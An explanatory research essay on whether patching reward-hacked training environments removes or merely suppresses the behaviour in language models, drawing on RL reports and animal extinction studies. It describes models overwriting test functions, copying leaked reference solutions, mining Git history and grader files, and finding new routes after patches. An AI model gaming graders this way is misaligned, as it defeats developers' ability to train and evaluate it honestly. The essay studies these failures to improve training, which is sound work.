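# Does patching a training environment remove an unwanted behavior or only suppress it?

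## What a patch changes, and what would count as removal

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns reward through a flaw in its training environment instead of doing the intended task. Developers who find it usually apply a patch, a change to the environment or its reward that makes the behavior impossible or stops it from earning reward, and then keep training the same model. The recorded rate of hacking normally falls, but it is less clear how the model has changed, because the rate can be just as low if the model still tends to hack but no longer has the opportunity.

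Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a simple example of the problem in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The environment graded each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), which checked the code against unit tests with known results. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned half a point. The loophole was that an answer could include its own version of run_tests(), which replaced the real one and let anything pass. No prompt suggested this to the model, but exploits came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten training runs without a countermeasure.

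The obvious patch is to lock the tests, so that the environment runs its own copy regardless of what the model submits. The model then gains nothing by overwriting them. Suppose training continues and overwriting disappears from the logs. Would the model still overwrite tests in another coding environment where they are writable? And would it pick up overwriting faster than a model that had never learned it?

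### How training changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determines what text the model produces in response to a given text. The model only takes in and returns text, so ordinary software called the harness carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. The agent is the model and the harness together.

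A training reward is a stand-in for what the designers want. If a robot earns reward for reducing visible clutter, it may hide things in the wrong cabinets, and training will strengthen that habit just as it would real tidying.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, saved during training, that developers can return to later. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a narrow set of examples or tasks.

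Wong and colleagues used an algorithm named GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and its arithmetic helps to explain what a patch does to learning. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in their case. In the form given by Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, each answer's reward r becomes an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. The algorithm then changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

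In an invented group of sixteen answers, four overwrite the tests and earn 3.5 points each, while the other twelve compile, fail the tests and earn 0.5. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. Each overwriting answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each honest failure about −0.6, so training makes overwriting more likely. If the tests are locked, the same sixteen answers all earn 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the group gives no training signal. If two of the honest answers had passed the locked tests, each would have an advantage of about +2.6. The other fourteen would each have about −0.4, whether they had tried to overwrite the tests or had just got the problem wrong.

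Attempts to overwrite therefore decline under a lock because they never succeed while honest work sometimes does, not because the lock penalizes them specifically. Once the model stops trying to overwrite, the algorithm has no attempts left to discourage.

### Kinds of patch

Locking the tests is one of several repairs, and two training reports from November 2026 show most of the others in use. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on coding, terminal and office tasks together. In one of their environments, CodeWorld, the agent has to build a feature in an existing code base. In an early run, the model exploited reference solutions left exposed in places such as build directories and package caches. This happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward. In other tasks, the agent read the official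 fix in the project's Git history, the stored record of its versions.

The team deleted the revealing history, the build files and the spare copies of the code. This makes the exploit impossible because there is nothing left to copy. They also isolated the test files and restored them, so that tampering could not affect the final score. The agent can still edit a test, but the exploit fails, as it does with the locked tests above.

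*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer record. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments, audited its logs every one to three days, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The fixes addressed broken tasks, crashed sessions and grading errors as well as reward hacks. The most widespread hacking problem was leaked reference material, which required fixes in 60 repositories. For example, feedback messages had listed hidden tests by name, and now give only correctness, scores and counts. Where the agent could find hidden tests on disk, the environment now copies them into a random directory when the agent submits its work and deletes them afterwards.

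Some loopholes are in the scoring itself, and the fix is to correct the reward. One of the Avalon-M1 tasks asked for a graphics driver, and in 93% of the visible shader-compilation cases the expected result was failure. A driver that reported failure every time could get most of the score. Submissions that did this scored 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. For faults of this type, the team mostly switched to chance-corrected credit, which gives a constant answer almost no credit. This kind of fix changes how much credit an output receives without forbidding any action.

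Correcting the reward can matter more than adding rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates how societies close loopholes one after another. In its simulations, exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function. Many of the added constraints addressed only the visible form of an exploit, and optimization produced behavior that satisfied their wording but kept the exploit.

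A penalty leaves the exploit possible but subtracts reward when a detector finds it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests a flat deduction. The method's weakness is that it depends on the detector. Wong and colleagues penalized answers flagged by a second language model or by a classifier applied to the trained model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking because the trained model learned to produce hacks that the detector missed.

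Zhang and colleagues also used penalties, against a different fault. On a set of office tasks, a lenient grader had given full reward to an attempt in which the harness rejected 90 malformed commands over 144 turns. Two training steps later, every attempt on these tasks contained such rejections. The repair took three rounds:

| Restarted from | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 70 | 0.1 deducted for each format error | Renewed degradation at step 146 |
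| Checkpoint 130 | Shorter limits on responses and turns | Collapse at step 187 |
| Checkpoint 170 | Attempt ends with zero reward at the first malformed command | Stable through step 270 |

The last arrangement worked, but each round started from a copy of the model saved before the latest collapse. The result therefore does not show whether the same rule would have removed the unwanted behavior from a model that had fully learned it.

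Finally, developers can withdraw an environment or a task. Zarov and colleagues list dropping as one of their remedies for misgraded and broken tasks. Withdrawal ends the reward for the exploit, but the model can then no longer learn in that environment that honest work earns more reward.

### Opportunity and propensity

All of these measures change the environment or its reward. They affect the agent's opportunity, meaning whether an exploit is available and whether it is rewarded. Propensity, by contrast, is how likely the agent is to take the action when it can. A patch alone doesn't change the model's weights, so if developers lock tests that a model has been overwriting, its propensity to overwrite them can change only through later training.

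*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) illustrates the difference. It tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. In one task, the agent had to extract matching identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 needed only two commands to list the task folder, find a metadata file meant for the grader, and copy the answers from it. Thaman then hardened the environments by restricting file access, protecting the grading files, randomizing intermediate outputs, and verifying individual steps. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference easily explained by chance.

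This is good news for anyone running an evaluation, since the models could evidently do most of the work without the shortcuts. However, it isn't evidence of a change in propensity. No model was trained between the two conditions, so the weights were the same and the whole fall of 5.7 percentage points must come from the environments. A model that would have read the metadata folder can't do so once the folder is gone, and the monitor has no access to flag. A low hacking rate after a patch in training doesn't show a change in propensity either. Training changes the weights, so propensity may have fallen too, but the rate in the patched environment can't separate that from the effect of the patch itself.

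Other evidence shows that a propensity can outlast a particular opportunity to act on it. After Zarov and colleagues removed the Git history from one family of coding tasks, the model fetched the repository or the official fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 audited sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues concluded that closing one route "often displaced the hack rather than removing it". The test is limited because the second route still earned reward, and training continued to reward the general habit of looking for the answer. But it does show that fixing one exploit can leave the broader strategy intact.

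Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, also removed the benefit of looking for existing answers. He gave nine coding models 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per task. The sandbox had no network access, and its Git history contained no later versions. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. Some searched for discarded Git objects, and others scanned the disk for a newer copy of the source code. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8. Its only flagged commands were package queries in a build-repair task, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

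Gui's categories are broad enough to include listing some system directories, so individual entries may reflect innocent behavior. The overall pattern is still hard to explain without a real propensity. Gui infers that the models learned the shortcut in leaky training environments, but his records cover only the behavior of finished models, not their training.

The experiment also doesn't clearly separate an exploit that is impossible from one that can be attempted but fails. An agent with a command line can nearly always type the command for an exploit, even when there is nothing to find. Logs of these attempts are often more informative about the model than its score.

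Some developers already treat a model's opportunity to hack and its propensity to hack as separate problems. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that probes coding environments for leaks. The developers then tighten the environments and run the agent again. They also prepared training data to address the model's own tendency to hack. Even closing all the leaks is difficult. Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation still available in 519 of the 2,698 released MiMo coding tasks.

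### A test for removal

To find out whether a behavior is gone, researchers have to restore the opportunity for it. Wu and Tang did this when they compared methods against reward hacking. They measured the hacking rate with write access to the tests, so the model could still overwrite them, and measured problem-solving without write access, so overwriting could not inflate the result.

A rate also has to be compared with a baseline, and zero is often the wrong one. In a medical chat environment built by Wong and colleagues, the model sometimes agreed with a patient's mistaken diagnosis before any training there, and a repair can hardly be expected to undo more than the training did. A better baseline is a never-trained control, a model that has had comparable training but never learned the behavior. Wong and colleagues produced theirs by training the same starting model on the same tasks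 with the loophole closed from the beginning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses the same design, training its controls on a version of its coding environment with all the known vulnerabilities patched. Because such controls have also practiced the task, a difference between them and the patched model is easier to attribute to the history of hacking.

Removal, then, means that the patched model behaves like the never-trained control under three conditions. It exploits the flaw no more often than the control when the loophole is reopened in the old context. It also shows the behavior no more often in new contexts, where the prompt, the tools or the type of task differ. Finally, it does not learn the behavior faster than the control when both are trained in an environment that rewards the exploit. The behavior is suppressed if its rate is low in the patched environment but the model fails any of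 these conditions.

Tests of relearning especially need the control. All ten Qwen3-4B runs discovered test overwriting without having learned it before, so a patched model learning it again would prove little. Only the difference in speed is informative, and speed also depends on other factors, such as the problem set. On an easier set of problems, 60% of the runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. A fair comparison needs the same problems for both models and several runs of each.

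There are degrees between removal and suppression. If H is the hacking rate of the model before the patch, P the rate after the patch and further training, and C the rate of the control, all measured with the loophole open, then (H − P) / (H − C) is the share of the learned excess that has gone. With invented rates of 80%, 20% and 0%, the share is 75%. For the same model, the share may be 100% in the old environment and only 50% in an unfamiliar one, so a single figure will rarely be enough to tell removal from suppression.

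There are three views of what happens when developers patch an environment and keep training the model. On the suppression view, the learned behavior stays in the model but is held back, and it can return later. This resembles extinction in animals, where a response declines once it is no longer rewarded but can come back. On the removal view, enough further training undoes what the model learned, until it can't be distinguished from a model that never hacked. On the prevention view, developers can't rely on either suppression or removal, and the only safe model is one that never learned the behavior or was restored from a checkpoint saved before it did.

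## The case for suppression: what extinction does in animals

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops coming, and after a few sessions it hardly presses at all. Psychologists use the word extinction for both this decline and the procedure that produces it. Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont, has long argued that extinction leaves the first learning in place and that the rat also learns that pressing no longer brings food here. This new learning depends heavily on the context in which the rat acquired it, usually the chamber with its particular smell, walls and floor. For a language model, the context would be the prompt, the tools, the format and the type of task.

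The main argument for the suppression view of patching comes from research on extinction in animals. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews four ways an extinguished behavior can return. It may come back when the context changes (renewal), when time passes (spontaneous recovery), or when the reward or shock occurs again by itself (reinstatement). Animals also often relearn the behavior faster than they first learned it (rapid reacquisition). All four effects would be hard to explain if extinction erased the original learning. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, report that extinction takes very similar forms in mammals, birds, fish, amphibians, insects and molluscs. Like Bouton, they hold that it does not erase what the animal learned.

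### Pavlovian and operant conditioning

Pavlovian conditioning teaches an animal that one event signals another. An experimenter plays a tone (the conditional stimulus) just before giving a rat a shock (the unconditional stimulus), and after several pairings the rat freezes when it hears the tone. To extinguish the fear, the experimenter plays the tone repeatedly without the shock. In both phases, the rat's behavior has no effect on whether it is shocked.

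In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A hungry rat presses a lever and a pellet drops into a cup. To extinguish the behavior, the experimenter leaves the lever in place but stops the pellets. This is much closer to what happens to an agent in reinforcement learning. Locking the tests, for example, stops the agent from earning reward by overwriting them.

Most of the older research is Pavlovian, so some of the evidence below concerns fear or salivation rather than reward-seeking. Anselme and Güntürkün point out that Pavlovian and operant conditioning differ in their psychological and neural mechanisms, although their behavioral effects are closely similar. There is also good operant evidence for renewal, the effect most directly relevant to a patched model.

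### Renewal

Researchers label renewal experiments with three letters, for the contexts of training, extinction and testing. In an ABA design, the animal learns a behavior in context A, undergoes extinction in context B, and returns to A for the test. In an ABC design, the test takes place in a third context. In an AAB design, training and extinction take place in the same context and the test in a different one.

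Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, tested all three designs with lever pressing. Their first experiment used two sets of chambers, contexts A and B, that differed in smell (pine cleaner or lemon extract), wall stripes and floor-bar arrangement. Thirty-two rats learned to press a lever for food in context A over five daily half-hour sessions. The pellets came on a variable-interval schedule, in which a press produces food only after an unpredictable wait, here averaging 30 seconds. The rats then had four daily sessions in which pressing produced no food, half of them in A and half in B. On the last day, every rat spent ten minutes in each context with the lever available and no food. A later experiment tested the ABC design with 16 new rats.

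| Design | Training | Extinction | Test | Pressing at test, compared with the extinction chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | More than ten times as high; all 16 rats pressed more |
| AAB | A | A | B | 67.2% higher; all 16 rats pressed more |
| ABC | A | B | C | Higher in 15 of 16 rats |

Moving rats from A to B lowered their pressing during extinction itself, so they probably pressed less in B regardless of extinction, which may explain part of the tenfold gap at the test. The AAB result doesn't have this problem, because those rats were tested in B and still pressed more than in A. Although pressing had never earned them food in B, they had also never experienced it going unrewarded there.

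More extinction does not reliably prevent a behavior from returning outside the extinction context. Bouton and colleagues repeated the AAB design with either four or twelve extinction sessions. The rats with twelve sessions pressed less overall at the test, but the difference between the two chambers did not shrink detectably, and 14 of the 16 rats still pressed more outside the extinction chamber. Bouton's review describes similar results for conditioned fear. In one experiment, rats had eight pairings of a signal with shock and then 84 presentations of the signal alone. Their fear had vanished after about 20 of these, yet it returned in the original chamber after all 84. Another group found no less ABA renewal after 100 extinction trials than after 20. Similarly, the hacking rate in a patched environment may stay at zero for most of the training without the additional steps making hacking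 any less likely to return elsewhere.

The amount of original training also affects renewal. In *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal*, Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton (2011) trained rats to press a lever in either 4 or 12 daily sessions. Longer training strengthened both ABA and ABC renewal, and training in several chambers also strengthened ABC renewal. If models behave similarly, a hack that a model has practiced for a long time in many environments should be harder to contain than one that developers catch early in a single environment.

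Renewal can be nearly complete. In an experiment by Crombag and Shaham (2002) that Bouton singles out, rats pressed a lever for intravenous infusions of heroin and cocaine during ten sessions, then had 20 sessions in which pressing delivered nothing. Rats that had gone through extinction in a different chamber pressed about as much when returned to the original chamber as they had at the start of extinction. Renewal can also be quite specific. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, the animals could choose among several levers, of which only the middle one delivered a reward. When returned to the training chamber, they briefly resumed both their old rate of pressing and their old distribution of presses across the levers. This makes it less likely that renewal is just a general burst of activity caused by a change of surroundings.

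The weaker designs do not always produce renewal. Before 2011, several laboratories had looked for AAB renewal of lever pressing and failed to find it, and one experiment found that extended extinction could abolish AAB renewal of conditioned fear. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports clear ABA renewal but no AAB renewal in rats that had learned that a cue predicted sucrose. In the ABC test, responding in the third chamber did not differ significantly from responding in either of the other two. Each experiment used 11 rats, so it could easily have missed a small effect, but not a large one.

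Even strong renewal shows only that much of the original learning survives extinction, not that all of it does. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, a review by Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, cites a 1983 experiment by Bouton and King in which renewed fear stayed below the fear of animals that had never undergone extinction, so some of the effect of extinction had carried over to the other context. The reviewers suggest that the contexts may have been similar enough for the new learning to generalize, or that extinction may have a component that does not depend on context. Researchers have also found some evidence for a third possibility, that extinction partly erases the original learning.

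### Spontaneous recovery

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov discovered that an extinguished response can return after just a pause. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a demonstration he gave during a lecture. A dog had learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. Pavlov sounded the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes and gave no food. By the last of these trials, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced three drops of saliva. Pavlov went on lecturing and tried the metronome again 23 minutes later. The dog started salivating after 5 seconds and produced six drops.

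The demonstration stopped before the response had disappeared, but complete extinction gave a similar result. In another of Pavlov's experiments, an assistant showed a dog meat powder out of its reach every three minutes. Macmillan's *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of conditioned salivation*, a textbook figure based on Pavlov's data, shows that the dog no longer salivated at the fifth and sixth presentations, but that the response had partly returned after a two-hour break.

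Pavlov concluded that extinction was a form of inhibition, an active process that holds back a nervous connection that still exists. The connection could not have been irreparably destroyed, because the response returned without any new pairing of metronome and food. Fatigue of the salivary gland could not explain extinction either, because a dog that continued to receive food after the signal kept salivating throughout the experiment.

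Pavlov also noticed that extinction could continue after the response had reached zero. If he kept presenting the unrewarded stimulus to a dog that no longer salivated, the response took longer to recover afterwards. The dog looked the same on each of these extra trials, so their effect was visible only in the later recovery. Similarly, a hacking rate of zero doesn't show how close a model is to hacking again.

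Spontaneous recovery is usually brief. In Bouton's laboratory, responding could be as strong on the first test trial as at the end of training, but usually not on the second. According to Anselme and Güntürkün, recovery grows with the time since extinction and weakens each time the experimenter repeats the procedure.

### Reinstatement

Pavlov also reported that giving the dog food, even without the signal, could speed up the recovery. Rescorla and Heth studied this effect in conditioned fear in 1975 and called it reinstatement. They found that a few shocks without the tone that had once signaled them reversed much of the effect of extinction.

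Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, repeated the result with a control group. They measured fear by how much a tone interrupted a rat that was pressing a lever for food. If D is the rate of pressing during the tone and E the rate just before it, the suppression ratio is

D / (D + E).

A ratio of 0.5 means that the tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stops pressing altogether.

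The rats first learned to fear a tone and a flashing light, each of which ended in a shock. They then heard the tone eight times without shock, over two days. The next day, one group of eight rats received four more shocks, each signaled by the light rather than the tone, while a control group of eight received none. When the tone sounded a day later, the average ratio was 0.46 in the control group and 0.13 in the group that had received the extra shocks. This means the control rats kept pressing at roughly 85% of their usual rate, and the others at roughly 15%.

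Another nine rats received the same light-shock pairings, but saw the light four times without shock before the tone came on. Their ratio was 0.42, almost the same as the control group's. Rescorla and Cunningham took this as evidence that extinction weakens the animal's internal representation of the shock, that new shocks restore it, and that a few presentations of the light without shock weaken it again. In their view, the link between tone and shock remains in place for most of this time but has little effect while the representation is weak.

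Bouton explains reinstatement differently. A rat shocked in a chamber learns to expect shock there, and this expectation revives its fear of the tone. In his experiments, reinstatement occurred only if the shocks were given in the chamber used for the test. Rescorla and Cunningham had anticipated this kind of explanation and doubted it, because their rats' ordinary pressing did not slow down as it should in a frightening chamber, and because a long stay in the chamber without shocks did not remove the effect. However, *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002) later found that shocks in the extinction chamber could bring back fear in a different chamber, but only if the rats had heard the tone in the first one. The dispute matters for what might trigger a return, but on both accounts the original learning survives extinction.

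Reinstatement also happens in operant experiments. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever may start again after it receives some free food.

### Rapid reacquisition

If extinction only suppresses a behavior, an animal should need less training to relearn it than it needed to learn it originally. Napier and colleagues tested this in 1992 with rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal. After extinction, the rabbits relearned the response significantly faster than rabbits for which the signal was new. Bouton notes that details of the procedure ruled out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as explanations. The untrained rabbits are the equivalent of a never-trained control for a patched model.

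Rescorla and Cunningham's experiments indicate how large the saving can be. At the end of their third experiment, the control rats hardly feared the tone, with a suppression ratio of 0.41. After a single new pairing of the tone with a shock, the ratio the next day was 0.03. In another experiment, rats learning about the tone for the first time still averaged about 0.36 on the third and fourth pairings. Reinstatement may explain part of the sudden change, because the new pairing also exposed the rats to a shock.

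Relearning isn't always fast. After many extinction trials, rats may relearn a fear or a taste aversion more slowly than they first learned it, and the same can happen with food signals when many extinction trials follow a short period of training. Bouton stresses that relearning can be slow even when other tests show that the original learning is intact. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of removal. A patched model could take as many steps to relearn the hack as a never-trained control takes to learn it, yet still hack readily in an unfamiliar environment, so the relearning test can't replace the tests in old and new contexts.

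### Bouton's retrieval account

Bouton proposes that an extinguished signal is ambiguous, and compares it to the word "Fire!", which people understand differently in a movie theater and in a shooting gallery. After training and extinction, the tone means both "shock is coming" and "no shock is coming", and the current context determines which meaning the animal retrieves. The same applies to a lever that has meant both food and no food. Because behavior depends on which memory the animal retrieves, it can change even if the stored memories stay the same.

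The meaning learned in extinction depends more on context than the original one. Changing the chamber after ordinary training usually has little effect on Pavlovian responses, whereas changing it after extinction brings the old response back, which is renewal. Animals can also learn from the outset that a signal means "no shock", and that learning transfers well to new chambers, so Bouton rejects the idea that learning *not* to respond is always tied to a place. Instead, the animal seems to treat the first thing it learns about a signal as a general rule and the second as an exception that holds in a particular context.

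The account also explains the other effects if context is defined broadly enough. Bouton counts drugs, moods, recent events and the passage of time as contexts. When rats underwent fear extinction under a tranquilizer, their fear returned once the drug wore off. On this view, spontaneous recovery is renewal in a new temporal context. Rapid reacquisition also fits, because rewarded trials normally follow other rewarded trials, so the first few rewards after extinction recreate part of the original training situation and cue the old behavior. In support of this, Ricker and Bouton mixed rewarded and unrewarded trials during relearning and found high responding just after a rewarded trial and much lower responding just after an unrewarded one.

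Treating time as a context has led to testable predictions. If recovery after a delay and renewal after a move both come from a failure to retrieve extinction, a reminder of extinction should reduce both. Brooks and Bouton presented a brief cue during extinction sessions and again just before the test, and it weakened spontaneous recovery in one experiment and renewal in another. The effects of time and place also add up, so rats tested in a different chamber after a delay recover more than rats that experience only one change.

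A further experiment that Bouton and colleagues describe in their review only partly fits the theory. Rats whose extinction trials came 4 minutes apart showed recovery after a 16-minute pause, while rats whose trials came 16 minutes apart did not. The theory predicts this, since 16 minutes was already part of the second group's extinction context. But rats that went from 16-minute spacing to a 4-minute pause also showed no recovery, although the interval had changed by just as much. A change in the interval is evidently not enough by itself to cause recovery.

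The account would explain why ABA renewal tends to be the strongest form. In an ABA test the animal leaves the context that cues extinction and returns to the one that cues the original training, whereas in an ABC test it only leaves the extinction context. In 2000, Harris and colleagues found evidence that the training context has this influence. Conditioning transferred freely between contexts before extinction, but afterwards it depended more on the context where it was learned. An AAB test favors renewal even less than an ABC test, because the animal leaves the context where both training and extinction took place.

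Chamber A might also promote pressing because rats associate it with food. Bouton, Todd and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment. During the extinction phase in B, one group of 16 rats also spent four 32-minute periods a day in A with the lever retracted and no food, which should have weakened any association between A and food. A second group of 16 stayed out of A. The extra time in A made no detectable difference, and all 32 rats pressed more in A than in B in the test. A's effect therefore seems tied to pressing the lever in that chamber, not to the chamber alone.

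The exact form of the new learning is somewhat uncertain. The idea of an ambiguous signal comes from Pavlovian work. For operant behavior, more recent experiments by Todd, Bouton and others suggest that the extinction context directly inhibits the particular response. This account is a little simpler and makes the same prediction for an animal that leaves the extinction context.

### Behavior stopped by punishment

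Extinction removes the reward, whereas punishment usually leaves it in place and adds something unpleasant, as a penalty does in a training environment. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for alcohol or cocaine in one chamber, then received shocks for some of their presses in another, where the drug was still available. The rats largely stopped pressing, but they started again when they were returned to the first chamber, with no drug and no shocks.

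Bouton and Schepers (2015) obtained the same result with food. Rats learned to press in context A. In context B, pressing still earned food but occasionally also produced a brief shock, and the rats pressed less. Pressing recovered when they were back in A, and in a second experiment it also recovered in a neutral third chamber. A comparison group received the same number of shocks at the same times, regardless of what they were doing. Those shocks did not suppress pressing, so the punished rats had learned that pressing led to shock and were not just afraid of the chamber.

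Rats trained side by side show about as much renewal and spontaneous recovery after punishment as after extinction, even though punishment often suppresses pressing more completely. But when pressing earns food again without shocks, extinguished rats relearn the habit faster than they first learned it, while punished rats take about as long as they did the first time. One explanation, based on the retrieval account, is that punished rats learned to hold back while food was still available, so the return of rewarded pressing changes the context less for them than for rats that underwent extinction without any food.

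### From animal procedures to patches

With some caution, each of the main kinds of patch can be matched to a procedure from the animal laboratory:

| Patch | Closest animal procedure | Result in rats |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can try the exploit, but it earns nothing (locked tests) | Extinction | Pressing falls and returns in other chambers |
| The exploit still works, but a detector triggers a deduction (penalty) | Punishment | Pressing falls and returns in other chambers; relearning is not unusually fast |
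| The agent cannot attempt the exploit at all | Retracted lever | No detectable effect on later pressing |

The last row is based on the experiment that gave rats additional time in chamber A. Sixteen periods there without a lever did not reduce pressing at the test, whereas in the earlier experiments, four sessions in A with the lever present had greatly reduced pressing there. Although this comparison is between separate experiments, it supports the conclusion that rats do not learn that pressing is no longer rewarded when they have no opportunity to press. A model may likewise learn nothing about an exploit from a patch that makes it impossible.

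The agent can usually still attempt the exploit after a patch, though, as the models in Gui's experiment did, so few patches are quite like a retracted lever. Each failed search during training is then an extinction trial if other answers in the group earn more reward.

Unlike plain extinction, most patched environments also reward honest work in place of the exploit. The nearest Pavlovian equivalent is counterconditioning, in which a tone that used to signal shock now signals food. The first learning survives this procedure too. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, rats that had learned to treat the tone as a signal for food became afraid of it again when they returned to the original chamber, when 28 days had passed, or when they received new shocks. In the operant equivalent, experimenters stop rewarding one response and reward a second instead. When they stop rewarding the second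 as well, the first returns, a relapse effect called resurgence.

It is less clear which renewal design a patched model resembles, because the model may be able to detect the patch. If it can't, training and extinction happen in the same context (A), and testing the model in a new environment (B) is an AAB test, for which the animal evidence of renewal is weakest. But many patches leave traces, such as a missing directory, a changed error message or a read-only file, and a model could learn not to hack when those traces are present. The patched environment would then be context B, and any environment that still looked like the unpatched one would be context A, as in the ABA design, where renewal is strongest.

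The match between animals and models has several weaknesses, some of them serious. The simplest involves the passage of time. A rat's brain and body change from day to day, but a stored model's weights do not, so nothing in them can recover spontaneously. If a model behaves differently a month later, the cause must be further training, a change in its inputs (including a date in the prompt) or chance variation in its output. Bouton would describe a change of inputs as a change of context, so for a model spontaneous recovery reduces to renewal.

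It is also doubtful that reinstatement carries over to models. A free pellet affects a rat regardless of what it has just done, but under GRPO an unearned reward given to every answer in the group provides no training signal. Free reward could matter if it came with text associated with the earlier environment, but that would again be closer to renewal.

Pavlov could carry extinction beyond zero because he could keep sounding the metronome after the dog stopped salivating. Once a model stops trying the exploit, however, training has no failed attempts to discourage. The model's weights continue to change because honest answers still differ in reward, but the animal results don't show whether those changes weaken the tendency to hack, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

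Anselme and Güntürkün argue that relapse is an adaptation to environments where food sources run out and refill. Bumblebees and hummingbirds return to flowers after the nectar has had time to replenish, and an animal that permanently forgot an empty feeding site would miss the new food. If natural selection produced relapse for this reason, there is less reason to expect it in a network without that history. The argument isn't decisive, because context-dependent learning may have simpler sources. *SSCC TD*, a reinforcement-learning model of conditioning, was applied to a renewal experiment with 40 pairings of tone and food followed by 28 extinction trials. The model can treat the combination of a tone and a chamber as a separate cue. Such a learner can reduce its expectation of food for the tone in one chamber and keep more of that expectation in another, without an evolved foraging strategy.

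The most important difference is in how learning changes the learner. A language model has no separate store for exceptions. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights in small steps toward higher reward, can alter the same weights that produced the hack. Bouton mentions that some influential theories of learning, including early neural-network models, imply that new learning destroys old learning, which he considers a defect in them as theories of animals. In artificial networks, this is a well-known practical problem called catastrophic interference, in which a network that trains on new material can lose what it learned before. The rat experiments show that a behavior can stop appearing entirely while most of the learning behind it survives, but they cannot establish that the same happens in a system that may overwrite its earlier learning as it trains.

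## The case for removal: how further training can undo what was learned

On the removal view, catastrophic interference can help developers, because enough training after a patch will also undo what the model learned about hacking. Animals may keep their old learning because brains have ways of protecting it that artificial networks may lack.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The idea that extinction is simply unlearning has a long history in psychology. Its best-known mathematical form is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, in which animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, use a version for fear conditioning. The animal predicts the shock by adding up the weights of the cues that are present:

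ŷ = max(Σ fᵢwᵢ, 0)

Here fᵢ is 1 if cue i is present and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the strength of the association between that cue and the shock. The prediction can't be negative because there is no such thing as a negative shock. After each trial, the weights change by

Δwᵢ = λfᵢ(y − ŷ),

where y is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not, and λ is the learning rate.

Suppose the tone is the only cue and λ is 0.3. The first pairing with shock raises the tone's weight from 0 to 0.3, the second raises it to 0.51, and after ten pairings it is 0.97. Each tone without a shock then removes 30% of the remaining weight, so ten such trials bring it down to 0.03. The rat would have almost no fear left to recover in another chamber, and it would need about as many pairings to relearn the fear as it did the first time.

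The rule is relevant to language models because it amounts to gradient descent on the squared prediction error. A learner that follows it is the simplest case in which later training directly changes what was learned earlier.

Paskewitz and colleagues argue that the rule is compatible with renewal, which psychologists have often taken as evidence against it, because the rule predicts complete unlearning only if the animal ignores its surroundings. Suppose the chamber also counts as a cue. When extinction begins in a new chamber, the tone has a weight of 1 and the chamber has a weight of 0. Both are present on every trial, so both lose the same amount. The rat stops showing fear when the tone has fallen to 0.5 and the chamber to −0.5. Their sum, the prediction, is then zero, which is correct, so further trials change nothing. In a third chamber, the tone still produces a prediction of 0.5.

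The extinction chamber, now a safety signal, protects half of the original association from unlearning. The same rule can therefore produce either removal or suppression, depending on whether the learner can distinguish the extinction context from the training context. The simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues also reproduce the weaker renewal seen when training and extinction share a chamber, although the simulated difference is small. The basic rule can't explain everything about extinction. To reproduce spontaneous recovery, for example, the researchers have to assume that negative weights fade with time while positive ones don't.

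### Partial erasure in animals

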